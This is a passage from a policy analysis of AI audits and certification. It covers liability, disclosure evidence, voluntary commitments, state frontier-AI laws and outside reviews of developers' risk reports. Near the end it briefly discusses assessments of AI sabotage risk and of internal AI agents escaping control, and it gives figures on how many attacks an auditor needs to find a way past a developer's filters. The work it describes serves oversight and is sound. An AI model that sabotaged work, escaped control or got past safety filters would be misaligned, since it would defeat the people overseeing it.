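Under the 2017 ruling, a certifier that checks less is less likely to find the evidence that would oblige it to investigate further. The EU partly addressed this problem in its medical device regulation, adopted the same year, which requires notified bodies to visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and to test products. A rule like this helps more than liability alone, because a certifier that skips the visit can't argue that it had no reason to be suspicious.

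SB 813 does not settle when injured people can sue an IVO, so California's general law will apply. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a state appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, because she had relied on the magazine's seal when she bought them. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the state's supreme court held that investors who lose money generally can't sue a company's auditor for ordinary negligence. A pedestrian hit by a certified car would probably find it hard to win against the assessor because they had not relied on any seal, as would an applicant rejected by the CV tool, because they had suffered no physical injury.

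Making it easier for injured people to sue auditors would give auditors more to lose from a lenient report, but it could also drive good auditors out of business. An auditor that charges $500,000 to examine a system may face a claim for $20 million if it misses a fault, and a small non-profit could not pay that or easily insure against it. A legislature could reduce this risk by capping damages or making auditors liable only for serious carelessness, but either limit would leave some injured people without full compensation.

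### What a pass does to the developer and the auditor

A law can give a passed audit no effect in court, treat it as evidence, create a presumption that the developer was careful, or make the developer immune from liability. Suppose a developer could find and repair a fault for $1 million. If it doesn't, there is a 10% chance the fault will cause $20 million of harm, and the injured people would have an 80% chance of winning in court. The developer's expected damages are $1.6 million, so the repair saves it money.

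Now suppose that an auditor misses the fault and passes the system. The two middle chances below are assumptions, chosen to show how the incentives change:

| Effect of the pass | Claimants' chance of winning | Expected damages | Value of the pass to the developer | Does the repair still pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 80% | $1.6 million | $0 | Yes |
| **Evidence** | 60% | $1.2 million | $0.4 million | Yes |
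| **Presumption of care** | 30% | $0.6 million | $1 million | No |
| **Immunity** | 0% | $0 | $1.6 million | No |

The fourth column also indicates how much the developer would pay for a lenient audit. As the legal protection from a passed audit grows, the developer has less reason to repair a fault and more reason to look for an auditor who won't find it.

If an audit has no effect in court, that pressure disappears, but developers also lose one of the main reasons to buy a voluntary audit. They may even avoid one, because a claimant's lawyer could use the report against them.

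Treating the audit as evidence gives the developer some reason to want a good one. The claimant's lawyer can question the auditor about its methods, its fee and the records it did not see. A superficial audit should therefore count for less, but only if the judge or jury can recognise that it is superficial. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, give courts more guidance than SB 813 does. They make bias testing relevant in discrimination cases, including its quality, scope and results and how the employer responded. If an audit had found that a retailer's CV-screening tool passed women at 70% of the rate for men, and the retailer had done nothing, the audit would help a rejected woman's case.

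The Business Software Alliance fears that companies will feel forced to buy audits in case a court asks why they had none. It wanted the law to state that the absence of an audit can't by itself establish negligence. Some of this pressure is useful, since a voluntary scheme needs customers. But as long as nobody has identified which standards count, companies have reason to buy the cheapest audit that might impress a court.

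The strength of a presumption depends on what it takes to rebut it. The May 2025 version of SB 813 would have let claimants rebut its presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. People who sue for negligence must already show that the defendant was careless, so this presumption might have changed little. The 30% in the table is based on a stronger presumption.

Supporters of the 2025 bill argued that reducing the risk of lawsuits would encourage both investment and greater care. Immunity would have attracted developers to the scheme. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, replied that courts can already take compliance with good standards into account. In their view, immunity makes the most difference when the certifier's standards are bad. The certifier would also have faced little risk. If a system it had certified caused significant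 harm, the attorney general could have revoked the certifier's designation, but the bill provided no other penalty.

A safe harbour can reward a company for finding faults rather than for passing an audit. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, shields a company from liability under that law if it discovers its own violation through testing. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so the protection does not remove injured people's claims under other laws. New York could waive some city fines for employers that publish a low impact ratio and fix the tool by a deadline, while still letting rejected applicants sue.

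## What publication achieves without penalties

Waiving fines would motivate few New York employers, because so far they have had little reason to expect a fine. Supporters of disclosure reply that a published finding can change a company's conduct even if no regulator acts on it, because customers may switch to another company.

### From a published finding to a lost sale

For customer pressure to make a company fix a published problem, customers must read the finding, understand it and be able to act on it. The company must also lose more if they leave than it would spend on the fix.

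Suppose the CV-screening vendor earns $10 million a year from employers and could raise the women's pass rate for $300,000. An audit showing the 0.70 ratio appears online. If 40% of the vendor's customers read it, half of those understand it and a quarter of those switch to a rival, the vendor loses 5% of its revenue, or $500,000, which is more than the repair would cost. If only 10% read it and the other shares stay the same, the vendor loses $125,000, which is less than the repair would cost. Because the shares multiply, one very small share is enough to make the loss smaller than the cost of the repair.

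Rejected applicants have little influence on this calculation because they don't buy the software and few are in a position to boycott an employer. In New York, most of them had no audit to read, since few employers posted one. Shoppers could see TRUSTe's privacy seal, but those who trusted it took it to mean more than it did.

### Letter grades in restaurant windows

Disclosure should work well for restaurant hygiene grades, because the grade is a single letter, customers see it as they choose where to eat, and they can usually walk to another restaurant.

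In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, the county began issuing a card after each hygiene inspection, with an A for 90 points or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Some cities in the county immediately made restaurants display the card, while others let owners choose whether to display it for some months.

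*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared inspection scores with the tax records of 13,544 restaurants. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but before grade cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its score. Where displaying the cards became mandatory, revenue rose by 5.7% at A restaurants and 0.7% at B restaurants, and fell by 1% at C restaurants. For a restaurant with average sales, the gain from an A was nearly $15,000 a year. Scores also rose, by 4.4 points where display was mandatory and 3.25 where it was voluntary, although owners who had a choice may have been preparing for display to become mandatory.

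Inspectors may have become more generous once a low grade could hurt a business, so higher scores don't prove that kitchens became cleaner. Jin and Leslie therefore checked hospital records and found that admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California. The finding became a standard argument for disclosure, and nearly 30 jurisdictions have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the result in 61% of the adoption debates it identified.

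Ho and colleagues then showed that the result was probably a mistake. The original analysis covered 1995 to 1999. They obtained records for 1983 to 2009 and found that one of the state's largest salmonella outbreaks had hit Southern California before the cards existed. Admissions in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were already falling when grading began. When they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they found almost the same apparent effect. The method also relied on the assumption that, outside Los Angeles, admissions for food-borne illness followed the same trend as admissions for other digestive disorders. Once they dropped that assumption and used a better comparison group, they found no significant effect.

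In their 2019 reply of the same title, Jin and Leslie maintain that admissions did fall relative to central and northern California. They concede that the fall is insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggest that the Los Angeles cards may have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but it can't explain a decline that began years before the cards, so the outbreak is the better explanation. Grading may still have prevented some illness, since Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the improved methods could miss even a substantial effect.

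Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and scores, so those findings still hold. The evidence therefore supports the claim that customers read the grades and acted on them, but not the claim that fewer people fell ill. The county could also close a restaurant that scored below 60 twice in a row or had a severe problem such as an infestation, so Los Angeles did not test disclosure without penalties.

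Other studies suggest that the effect of a grade depends on where people see it and how reliable it is. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study run with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' purchase intentions by 12% at low-scoring restaurants relative to the others. A prominent warning reduced them by a further 9% and made a restaurant less likely to receive a second warning. But in *Fudging the Nudge*, which covers more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, Ho found serious flaws in how grading worked. In New York, scores differed so much between inspectors that the grades were unreliable, and customers could learn little from them about a restaurant's hygiene.

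### Face-analysis companies, named and unnamed

The strongest evidence that publicity can change AI products comes from audits of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three such products for their study *Gender Shades*: one from Microsoft, one from IBM, and Face++ from the Chinese company Megvii. They sent the companies anonymised results in December and published them with the companies' names in February 2018.

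In August 2018, Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test on the same set of photographs, which they had not given to any company. They added products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the error rates for the groups each product handled worst and best:

| Product | Named in the first study | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
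|---|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft** | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| **Face++** | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| **IBM** | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| **Kairos** | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| **Amazon** | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

In the second test, all five products made the most errors on darker-skinned women. Amazon's misclassified 31.4% of them and none of the lighter-skinned men. The three named companies had all released new versions within about six months of receiving their results, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

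Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so nobody knows whether they improved more slowly than the named companies. They may also have differed from those companies in ways unrelated to being named. IBM released its new version 66 days after receiving its results, so some of the work may already have been under way. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to the study when they announced their updates. The publicity probably made them treat the problem as more urgent, but the comparison can't show how much of the improvement it caused.

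The researchers also did not measure whether any company lost customers. The pressure may have come from the press or the embarrassment of appearing next to a competitor with a better score. Conditions were otherwise unusually favourable. The result was easy to understand, the buyers were software developers who could choose another supplier, and fixing the problem made the product more accurate overall. A CV-screening vendor whose clients are happy with the tool's choices would have less reason to change it.

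Even a successful repair can fix less than it appears to. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, which counted only answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence. The outside test found 16.97%. Better results at guessing sex are also weak evidence of accuracy at identifying individuals, a task on which federal tests later found large racial disparities across the industry. To improve its software, IBM also assembled a dataset of people's photographs from the website Flickr without their consent.

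### Promises to the White House

Sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments on AI with the White House between July 2023 and July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, protect model weights from theft and report on the models' limits. The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments and created no system for checking whether the companies kept them.

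In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that the companies had kept their commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, and gave the company a one for each indicator that these showed it had met and a zero for each of the others.

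The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest with 13%. All the companies had promised to help citizens understand the technology, but none showed that it had done so. The average for protecting model weights was either 17% or 23%, because the paper gives the data-analytics company Palantir zero on this commitment in one place and full marks in another.

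A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, since only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. High scores can also mislead. The average for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models received full marks.

The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because the researchers had no comparable scores from before the companies signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the commitments mainly attracted companies that would have done much of what they promised anyway.

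The study is better evidence that outsiders struggle to understand what companies publish. Two researchers scored every item separately and disagreed on 117 of 480, or about one in four. They blame much of this on vague commitments, such as the promise to "protect children". A journalist or customer with only a few hours to read them would do worse. Companies also judge themselves generously. Salesforce, for example, cited its programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, without stating that the programme covered its AI systems.

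Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, suited to what each company does, and regular reports on how the company has met them. Repeated scoring would also help. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates AI developers every year on 100 indicators, can at least show whether a company discloses more than it used to. But a company can raise such scores by publishing more about what it already does, so a higher score does not necessarily mean better conduct.

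### How procedures come to count as compliance

Publishing a procedure can also protect a company that has changed nothing. Selbst predicted that companies would turn impact assessments into symbolic compliance, drawing on the work of Lauren Edelman, a Berkeley professor of law and sociology (not the Edelman who studied TRUSTe).

Edelman's theory begins with vague laws. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not spell out how employers should comply. In response, employers set up equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies, copying one another until these measures seemed normal. Lawyers advised clients that the measures would protect them and made the same argument in court. Judges, many of whom had run or represented large organisations, came to treat the measures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law. In this way,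 employers helped to decide what the law required of them.

In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) analysed a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on job discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They looked for deference, where a judge inferred that an employer had not discriminated because it had a policy, without seriously examining whether the policy worked. Deference became more common over the period.

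*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) found that employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred in this way. It describes a case from 2000, *Leopold v. Baccarat*, in which a woman accused her supervisor of harassment. Her employer's policy told her to complain first to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court recognised these flaws but still ruled for the employer, saying that "any reasonable policy will do".

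The link between deferring to employers' policies and ruling for employers was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to side with employees, so a bias towards employers doesn't seem to explain it. A judge may still decide a case on other grounds and mention the policy afterwards to support the decision, and a study of written opinions can't fully rule that out. The sample also ends long before employers used AI to screen applicants. Even so, a court could treat the retailer's bias audit as proof of care without asking what ratio it found, and a bad result would then help the retailer as much as a good one.

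In *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999), accounting professor Michael Power explains why audits themselves may miss the conduct that matters. He traces the spread of auditing to political demands for accountability. The London School of Economics, where he works, describes how auditing expanded from gathering evidence about an organisation's performance into a way of governing it. As it did, auditors paid less attention to results and more to internal controls, the systems by which an organisation supervises itself. Organisations in turn reshaped their work so that auditors could check it.

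An auditor following this approach might ask whether the CV vendor holds a monthly meeting on bias and keeps minutes. The vendor's staff then learn to produce good minutes, which leaves them less time to work on the tool. Power argues that audits often have such harmful side effects because they impose their own values on the organisation.

Checking controls is sometimes sensible, because an auditor can't inspect every decision by a system that makes millions, and a good control may catch faults that a small sample would miss. But somebody has to test whether the control works, and TÜV Rheinland never tested PIP's implants.

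The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues that companies can easily absorb the cost of procedural requirements. This helps explain why many of them support audits and voluntary frameworks while opposing stricter rules. Their support doesn't prove that audits are useless, since a company may also prefer a cheap rule that works, but it is a reason to ask what the company would have to change.

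### What insiders, journalists and litigants can do with the records

Defenders of these procedures reply that even a half-hearted audit or assessment creates records that other people can use. For example, a whistleblower could expose the effects of Facebook's formula for angry reactions only because the company's own data scientists had studied them.

Published audits can also help outsiders catch a regulator's mistakes. New York's Comptroller did so by rechecking hiring-tool audits that the city's department had already reviewed, although the audits had not made the employers comply.

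Campaigners can use rankings in a similar way. Wang and colleagues cite research by Kogen (2024) on the 2018 Corporate Accountability Index, which scored technology and telecommunications companies on their respect for users' rights. Kogen reviewed internal documents, interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, and concluded that the index gave social movements clear and newsworthy information. This is evidence that campaigners found the scores useful, but it doesn't show that companies treated users better as a result.

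The political influence of *Gender Shades* lasted longer. Amazon shareholders cited it when they asked the company to stop selling face recognition to police, and then-Senator Kamala Harris cited it in letters to federal agencies. In June 2020, IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to police until Congress regulated the technology. These decisions followed mass protests against racism, so they can't be credited to the study alone. The researchers were also outsiders who chose their own test and published what they found. A report that a company commissions and edits might not have given campaigners anything to quote.

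A company's own documents can help people who sue it, if the court reads them closely. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), a woman claimed that her employer had denied her a promotion because of her sex. The company replied that its anti-nepotism policy ruled her out because her husband also worked there. As Krieger and colleagues recount, the court examined the policy and found that the company had often not applied it to men whose wives were employees. Promoting her would not have broken the policy anyway. She won, partly because the company had written down a rule that the court could compare with its conduct.

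She also needed a law that banned sex discrimination. Without one, she could have proved that the company ignored its own policy and still had no claim.

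## Frontier developers audited against their own safety frameworks

Developers of the most capable AI models have also written rules for themselves, called frontier AI frameworks, that set out how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models. California can already fine large developers that break their own frameworks. New York will be able to do so from 2027 and Illinois from 2028, when it will also require a yearly outside audit.

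### Threshold, test and safeguard

In a typical framework, the developer names an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests new models for it and promises extra safeguards for any model that has it. The level of ability that requires these safeguards is called a capability threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. For models above this threshold, Anthropic promises to filter dangerous requests, control which customers can bypass the filters, continually try to break its own defences, and take security measures.

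Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. An auditor could therefore check whether the filters are running, but would find it harder to show that Anthropic should have switched them on earlier.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes numbers. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, to two years' progress in one, and automation is a plausible cause. For example, if computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 9-fold, and a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). But Anthropic itself decides how to measure progress and judges how fast it would have been without AI's help.

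Anthropic also decides when to rewrite the policy. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

### What California and New York make binding

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) puts the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The computing threshold does not measure danger, so a developer that learns to train an equally dangerous model with fewer operations could keep that model outside the law.

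A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters, including thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by an AI system acting without human oversight. But it lets the developer choose the thresholds, tests and safeguards.

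Most of the binding duties are therefore procedural. The developer must review its framework every year, summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and report serious safety incidents. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how it follows its framework. If a developer finds that its model can help make a nerve agent, it can still release the model without breaking SB 53, as long as its framework allows the release, it applies the safeguards it promised, and it reports honestly.

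The duty to follow the framework imposes substantive limits only if the developer writes them into the framework. A promise never to release a model above some threshold is legally binding until the developer withdraws it. The developer must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. This seems to allow a developer to change its framework, release a model under the new version and publish the change weeks later.

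New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The replacement text, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no such ban and largely follows California's law. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

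| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| **Who sets the thresholds** | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| **Deadline for reporting a serious incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Yearly outside audit** | No | No | Yes |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

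### The Illinois audit

The Illinois House passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

The enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the same large developers as California's law. Each developer must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has met the act's framework requirements, which include writing a framework that covers the ten matters, following it and publishing the required reports. The act does not require the auditor to assess whether the safeguards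 are adequate.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the state does not have to approve the choice. The fee may not depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor may also sell the developer advice. The act also doesn't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

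Unlike California's new laws on auditors, the Illinois act gives the auditor a legal right to evidence. The developer must give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act, but can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The act doesn't expressly mention access to the models. A developer could argue that "materials" means only documents, and an auditor could reply that verifying a filter requires trying to get past it.

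The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have the power to do their job. The auditor must disclose its methods, the information it reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest.

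The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The act exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, but gives them no express right to demand one. An official deciding whether to sue may therefore see only what the public sees of the audit.

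Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which apply if a developer breaks its own framework, makes misleading statements or fails to have an audit. An unfavorable audit report is not itself a violation, though the conduct it describes may be. The act sets no penalty for a careless auditor.

### "Generally accepted auditing standards"

The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American financial auditing, "generally accepted auditing standards" are an established set of rules for planning an audit, gathering evidence and reporting the conclusion. Auditors check the company's accounts against a separate set of accounting rules. Frontier AI safety has no accepted equivalent of either set.

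According to the technology website anintent, NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, objected to the bill on the grounds that there were no recognised standards for frontier audits and no certified auditors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to develop the expertise.

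Some financial auditing rules transfer easily to audits of safety frameworks, such as keeping records and disclosing which evidence was unavailable, but they don't cover how thoroughly an auditor should test a safeguard. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that its filters will be "difficult to bypass", and one attack in 200 gets through. If attacks succeed or fail independently, an auditor who tries 100 attacks has a 39% chance of finding a weakness, while one who tries 1,000 has a more than 99% chance. A third auditor might only read the developer's own test results, and all three could say that they followed best practice.

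The act does not instruct any agency to settle the question. The emergency management agency must report every year from January 2029 and can recommend changes to the law. New York's new AI office, by contrast, can write rules, but the state does not require audits.

The open wording lets auditors adopt better methods without waiting for new legislation. But the first audits are likely to shape what counts as accepted practice, and the developers will choose the auditors. If those auditors do little more than read documents, a later auditor who wants to spend six weeks attacking the filters will have to justify the cost to the client.

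### A strict promise broken and a weak promise kept

Suppose two developers release equally capable models. In the same test, each model raises by 15 percentage points the share of science graduates who can write a workable plan for making a toxin.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| **Threshold in its framework** | A rise of 10 points | A graduate could make the toxin with no other help |
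| **Has the model crossed it?** | Yes | No |
| **Promised safeguards** | Filters, two-person control of the weights and 1,000 hours of outside attacks before release | "Appropriate" measures |
| **Actual safeguards** | Filters, two-person control and 700 hours of attacks | Training to refuse dangerous requests |
| **Audit result** | Material deviation | Substantial compliance |

Developer A protects the public better, but its auditor reports a fault and A may have to pay up to $1 million, while Developer B gets a clean report. A's auditor might decide that A had "substantially complied" overall, but would still have to describe the missing 300 hours if it considered them material.

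A's easiest response is to change its framework to promise outside attacks "of suitable length". It would have to publish a justification for the change, but could then pass the next audit without doing any more testing.

The penalty may not even make A keep its original promise. Suppose A has revenue of $500 million a year, the lowest the law covers, and finishing the tests would delay the launch by two weeks. A takes in about $19 million in that time. If the delay costs it one-tenth of this, or $1.9 million, A would save money by skipping the tests and paying the maximum penalty for a first violation.

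An auditor would have one plausible but untested argument against B. The act requires a framework to describe the thresholds a developer uses to identify models that "could pose a catastrophic risk". If B's threshold is so high that it misses such models, the framework arguably fails to meet this requirement. B would answer that the act asks only for a description of its approach, which it has supplied.

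Defenders of the law can point out that before it, A could have skipped the 300 hours without breaking any rule on frameworks, and outsiders would probably never have known. Anintent reported that Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, described the situation before the Illinois act as one where "AI companies grade their own homework". A developer that now advertises strict safeguards to reassure customers takes a legal risk if it doesn't maintain them.

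The audit can also reveal weaknesses that aren't apparent from the framework. If B's head of safety has no power to delay a launch, the auditor should report it, even though B kept every promise. The law firm Cooley warns developers that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. This suggests developers will take the audits seriously, though Cooley also advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which could let them withhold some documents from opponents in court.

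Officials can learn from weak promises too. Because both frameworks are published, anyone can see that A's threshold is far stricter than B's, and a legislature could use A's as the model for a common rule. The state will also receive incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally. Giving officials this information is probably the best argument for the act, although heavy redactions would weaken it. But the specific promises that are easiest to learn from are also the ones that expose a developer to penalties.

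### How developers have revised their promises

Developers were changing their safety commitments before anyone could audit them. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, that allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment. It also removed persuasion from the categories of severe risk that it tracks, saying it would handle it through its rules on model behaviour and use.

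Google DeepMind made the opposite change that September, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The company said this built on its research into how AI systems can manipulate people. Auditors who judged each company by its own framework would look for this danger at Google DeepMind but could ignore it at OpenAI.

Anthropic made a more fundamental change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable. In February 2026, the company announced a third version, which separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

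Anthropic's stated reason is competition. It argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened.

The difference between Anthropic's own plan and its recommendations for the industry is clearest for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably or cause catastrophe with stolen weights. In its own plan, it promises to extend at least its existing level of protection to more uses and to advise policymakers on the most likely threats. An auditor checking the company against its own commitments would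 test only the promises in the plan.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a single company, but every competitor can make it too. If they all do, each will wait for the others to accept strict limits. Anthropic itself concludes that the recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and judged whether their safety arguments were adequate.

Anthropic released the new version less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but the timing does not show that legal penalties made it weaken its promises, because Anthropic says it handles its duties under that law in separate compliance frameworks. An Illinois auditor may therefore examine a document that few people have read, while the public assumes the audit covers the better-known policy. The ban on misleading statements offers some protection because it covers statements about catastrophic risk,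 as the law defines it, wherever a developer makes them.

Goals without legal force can still produce results. Anthropic aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal system that could find ways around its filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met the goal in October 2026, after comparing the system with outsiders' attacks on its biological-weapons filters. The goal was specific enough that a failure would have been clear, but Anthropic judged its own success. In November 2026, its chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had voluntarily delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

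### What outside reviewers could conclude

The non-profit METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read an unredacted draft of the report and agreed that two Claude models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the AI itself that could contribute to a later catastrophe.

METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of a later report, on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to unredacted text. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* found that the second version generally presented the evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places.

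METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing unsuitable, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the argument overlooked the danger that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

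METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk but did not think Anthropic had shown it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

An Illinois auditor might have passed the same report. If Anthropic's framework had promised a risk assessment and a published summary, the auditor could have confirmed that both existed without deciding whether the survey proved anything. METR judged the reasoning, which is more useful to someone worried about the risk, but it could not make Anthropic correct that reasoning. METR expected the company to revise the report and published a second review, covering the anticipated changes, alongside the first.

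Whether such a review happens depends largely on the company. According to Anthropic, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has had the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers since April 2026. The blogger thezvi (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested a review for the August 2026 report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to the thresholds for automated research and novel weapons that preceded the August report. Under its policy, Anthropic promises a review by at least one disinterested outsider once its models cross the automated-research threshold, but the company itself decides when they have crossed it.

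METR's exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 avoided the problem of developers A and B. METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside the companies would escape control, not whether each company followed its own framework, so a company could not have done better by promising less beforehand. METR considered whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report* describes how METR tested internal models, read their reasoning and surveyed 349 technical staff about their use of AI. But taking part was voluntary, so a company like developer B could have declined.

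## Binding duties and risk thresholds behind the procedure

A company like developer B can decline an outside review of its risks and still pass an audit against promises it wrote itself. A legislature can remove both options by backing the procedure with a legal rule. The rule might do no more than let injured people sue after an accident, or it might ban the release of a model until the government approves it.

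### From lawsuits to approval before release

General liability is the weakest backstop. An injured person can sue a careless developer under ordinary law, without a new regulator or an agreed test. But the developer pays only after someone is hurt, and only if that person can trace the injury to the developer's system. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposed framework for frontier AI, nevertheless thinks liability for severe harms would give the framework's other duties consequences. It objects that the framework states liability only as a single principle, which others would have to turn into a standard that courts can apply.

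A precise safety rule can make such lawsuits easier to win. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software sold from 9 December 2026. If claimants show that a product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage they suffered, the court presumes the product was defective. The directive covers injuries and damaged property but not lost job opportunities, so it would not help a woman rejected by the CV-screening tool.

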